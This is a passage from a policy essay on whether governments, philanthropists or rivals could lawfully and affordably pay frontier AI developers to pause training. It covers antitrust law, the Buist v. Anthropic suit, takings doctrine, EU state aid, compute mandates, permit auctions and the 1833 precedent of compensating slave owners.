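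A large government could afford $23.5 billion, which is close to NASA's annual budget. The highest estimates add up to $663 billion, almost a tenth of what the US federal government spends in a year, and no legislature is likely to approve that for two companies. A philanthropist would struggle to pay either sum. The Gates Foundation, one of the largest in the world, spends around $9 billion a year, which would just cover Anthropic's low price before any bonuses. Charitable money would achieve more if it paid for auditors or contract design and governments made the main payment.

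### When competitors agree to stop

A leading developer could pay another to wait, since it has the money and a reason to want more time, but this is the arrangement most likely to be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements, including deals between competitors to limit output, as illegal per se, which means the companies cannot defend them by showing they had good reasons.

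Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could put a formal pause agreement in the second category. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, mutual checks and penalties for cheating, would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

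Drug companies provide the closest precedent for paying a competitor to wait. Suppose a brand-name drug earns its maker $100 million a year. If a generic version arrives, the maker will earn $40 million a year and the generic company $20 million. The maker can instead pay the generic company $30 million a year to stay out of the market, which leaves the maker with $70 million. Both companies then earn more than they would by competing, and patients keep paying the old price.

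In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a deal of this kind over AndroGel, a testosterone gel. Its maker, Solvay, had sued Actavis for patent infringement. To settle, Actavis agreed to delay its generic until 2015, about five years before the patent expired, and Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years, officially for help with marketing. The court told lower courts to judge such payments under the rule of reason, rather than treat them as automatically illegal or approve them just because Solvay held a patent. It also told them to treat a large, unexplained payment as a sign that the companies were sharing the profits of avoiding competition.

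An AI developer that paid a rival not to train would have a weaker case than Solvay, whose patent might have lawfully kept the generic off the market. No leading developer has a comparable right to stop others from training, so such a payment looks more like the deal in *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990). In that case, a company teaching bar exam courses shared revenue with a competitor that had agreed to stay out of Georgia, and the Supreme Court held the agreement illegal on its face.

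An outside buyer is in a better position because it does not profit from weaker competition. It could sign a separate contract with each developer and forbid them to negotiate with one another. Felstead considers a similar structure, in which each company contracts separately with a shared auditor, more defensible than a direct pact, but notes that it still resembles a joint restraint if one company's result forces another to stop. Making the contracts depend on every developer signing is the cheapest way to buy a pause, but it would carry the same legal risk.

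Informal approval from a government official doesn't remove that risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld oil companies' convictions for price fixing, although the companies argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it. Felstead prefers a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability levels, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy, but he sees no sign that one is coming soon. He suggests that in the meantime the antitrust agencies could explain when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason.

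### The September essay and Buist v. Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He asked the US government to mediate talks between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed the same day, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

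Altman later said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". His reaction makes an exemption unlikely while he is in office, and it also makes his administration unlikely to pay developers for restraint.

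In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September, four paying AI subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would require. They want to represent subscribers across the country and seek an injunction and triple damages. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for rules or for an exemption.

Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint describes the alleged agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint also cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. As of early December 2026, no outlet appears to have reported a ruling.

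The plaintiffs may well lose, since executives can agree in public that an industry should slow down without promising one another anything. A signed contract would be much easier to attack. Suppose 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a court finds that a one-year pause made the service worth 5% less. Each subscriber has lost $12, or $600 million in total, and tripling the damages brings them to $1.8 billion. Developers would probably ask a buyer to cover that risk as well.

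### Would a compulsory pause require payment?

A government that can legally order a pause without compensation has little reason to pay full price for a voluntary one. In the United States, whether the government must compensate developers for a pause it orders depends on the Constitution's Takings Clause, which bars it from taking private property for public use without compensation.

*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains how courts apply the clause to regulation. A rule that destroys all of a property's economic value may automatically count as a taking. Otherwise, courts ask how much value the owner has lost, whether the rule upset the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and whether the government's action resembles an outright seizure. The paper is about forced disclosure of trade secrets, but the same tests would apply to a pause.

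A developer that could still serve customers would have trouble showing that its chips had lost all their value. It could argue that it had invested hundreds of billions of dollars expecting to train, but two Supreme Court decisions suggest that this might not be enough. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. In *Central Eureka Mining* (1958), it denied compensation to the owners of gold mines the government had closed during the Second World War to free workers and equipment for more urgent uses. Neither case involved anything as valuable as a frontier AI company, so developers would sue.

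For trade secrets, Musser recommends giving companies a way to claim compensation without challenging the whole law. The Supreme Court accepted an arbitration system for pesticide makers in 1984, whereas a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts tobacco law that offered no compensation. A law ordering an AI pause could similarly let developers take compensation claims to a tribunal, so that training would stop while the tribunal decided them.

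Trade secrets would also complicate a compulsory compute audit, particularly if the law required a developer to publish details of its research. Under a payment contract, the developer agrees to the audit in advance, so it has fewer grounds to sue.

### European rules on subsidies

A European Union member state that wants to pay a developer has to consider the rules on state aid, which generally prohibit public money that favours particular companies and could distort competition between member states. The government must notify the European Commission and wait for approval before paying. If it doesn't, the Commission can order the company to return the money with interest.

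A government that claimed to be buying a service at a fair price would struggle to prove it, because nobody else buys pauses. The Commission's doubts about Germany's coal payments suggest that it would also question compensation for profits from models that did not yet exist. A payment from the EU's own budget would avoid the state-aid procedure if the Commission managed the money itself. The Commission might also scrutinize a payment from the US government, because since 2023 it has been able to investigate foreign subsidies that distort competition inside the EU. A developer that used the money to cut prices for European customers would risk such an investigation.

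### Mandates and permits

A mandate would make the developers bear the cost. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed several mandates in August 2026. The strictest reserves all compute for outside customers, and they think the US government could start with it after almost no preparation. The government would then move to a more lasting rule, such as 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities.

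Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would therefore pay for the compute and give its competitors the benefits. Lifland and colleagues propose starting the safety share at about 5%, in case companies misuse it, and raising it once the system works.

They would eventually prefer to limit risk directly, for instance by requiring each company to keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors. A company could then speed up whenever it had good evidence that its work was safe. Paying for idle months gives a developer no incentive to improve safety, since it earns the same amount whether or not it does. However, the proposal lists subsidies, along with taxes and fixed limits, among the ways to change what companies do.

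Under a permit system, developers would pay to train instead of being paid not to. In the earlier example with ten announced runs, a buyer spent $27 billion to prevent three. Suppose the government instead auctions a single permit to train. The developers of the six idle runs bid nothing, and the other four bid up to the value of their runs, which are worth $1, $2, $3 and $6 billion. The developer with the most valuable run wins and pays the government about $3 billion, and the same three runs are prevented.

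The auction avoids adverse selection because nobody needs a permit for a run that will never happen. But it requires the power to ban training without a permit. Christoph's scheme of tradable compute permits has the same advantage and limit.

### Refusing to bargain, or offering access

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the idea that developers should have to agree to stop training. In their view, superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including the people who built it. On that view, a company's lost profits matter no more than they would in a ban on any other lethal product.

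Refusing to bargain works only for someone with the power to stop the companies. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, which is why they want an international treaty. Contracts could pay developers not to train while governments negotiate it, but this plan would fail if the contracts persuaded politicians that the problem was already under control.

Countries could offer one another access to AI, instead of money, in return for not training frontier systems. The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace" applies this to AI. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier development, share the benefits with countries that joined them, and keep others from acquiring dangerous systems.

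Access to AI models has advantages over cash. A government that fears falling behind wants AI more than it wants a few billion dollars, and a country that already runs powerful models can provide access fairly cheaply and withdraw it if the recipient cheats. But the recipient could distill the models, which would help it approach the frontier it had promised to stay away from. A promise of future technology can also fail, like a promise of money. North Korea was still waiting for its civilian reactors when the Agreed Framework collapsed.

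### Paying the people who create the risk

Many people would find it offensive to pay companies billions of dollars not to do something dangerous. Environmental law usually requires the polluter to pay, and these payments would reverse that principle. The companies are also among the most valuable in the world, and they chose to build a technology that some of their own leaders call a threat to humanity. Paying them could encourage other companies to become dangerous in order to receive public money.

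The main practical reply is that the parties can sign a contract without first proving wrongdoing or winning a court case, and a developer that has agreed to stop is more likely to let auditors in and less likely to spend years in litigation. Asking developers to stop without offering anything in return has a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no lab paused.

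Britain faced a harsher version of this choice when it abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Few people would now defend paying the owners instead of the enslaved. The money helped overcome the owners' resistance in Parliament, but Britain was buying their consent to a permanent ban, so they could not resume slavery when the payments ended.

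An AI buyer could try to get something similar by paying only developers that support a law limiting training, and withholding the last instalment until the law takes effect. It could also make the payment a loan that a developer must repay if it resumes frontier training before the law takes effect. Either condition would reduce the reward for creating the risk, but a developer that expected to profit from training soon would be less willing to sign.
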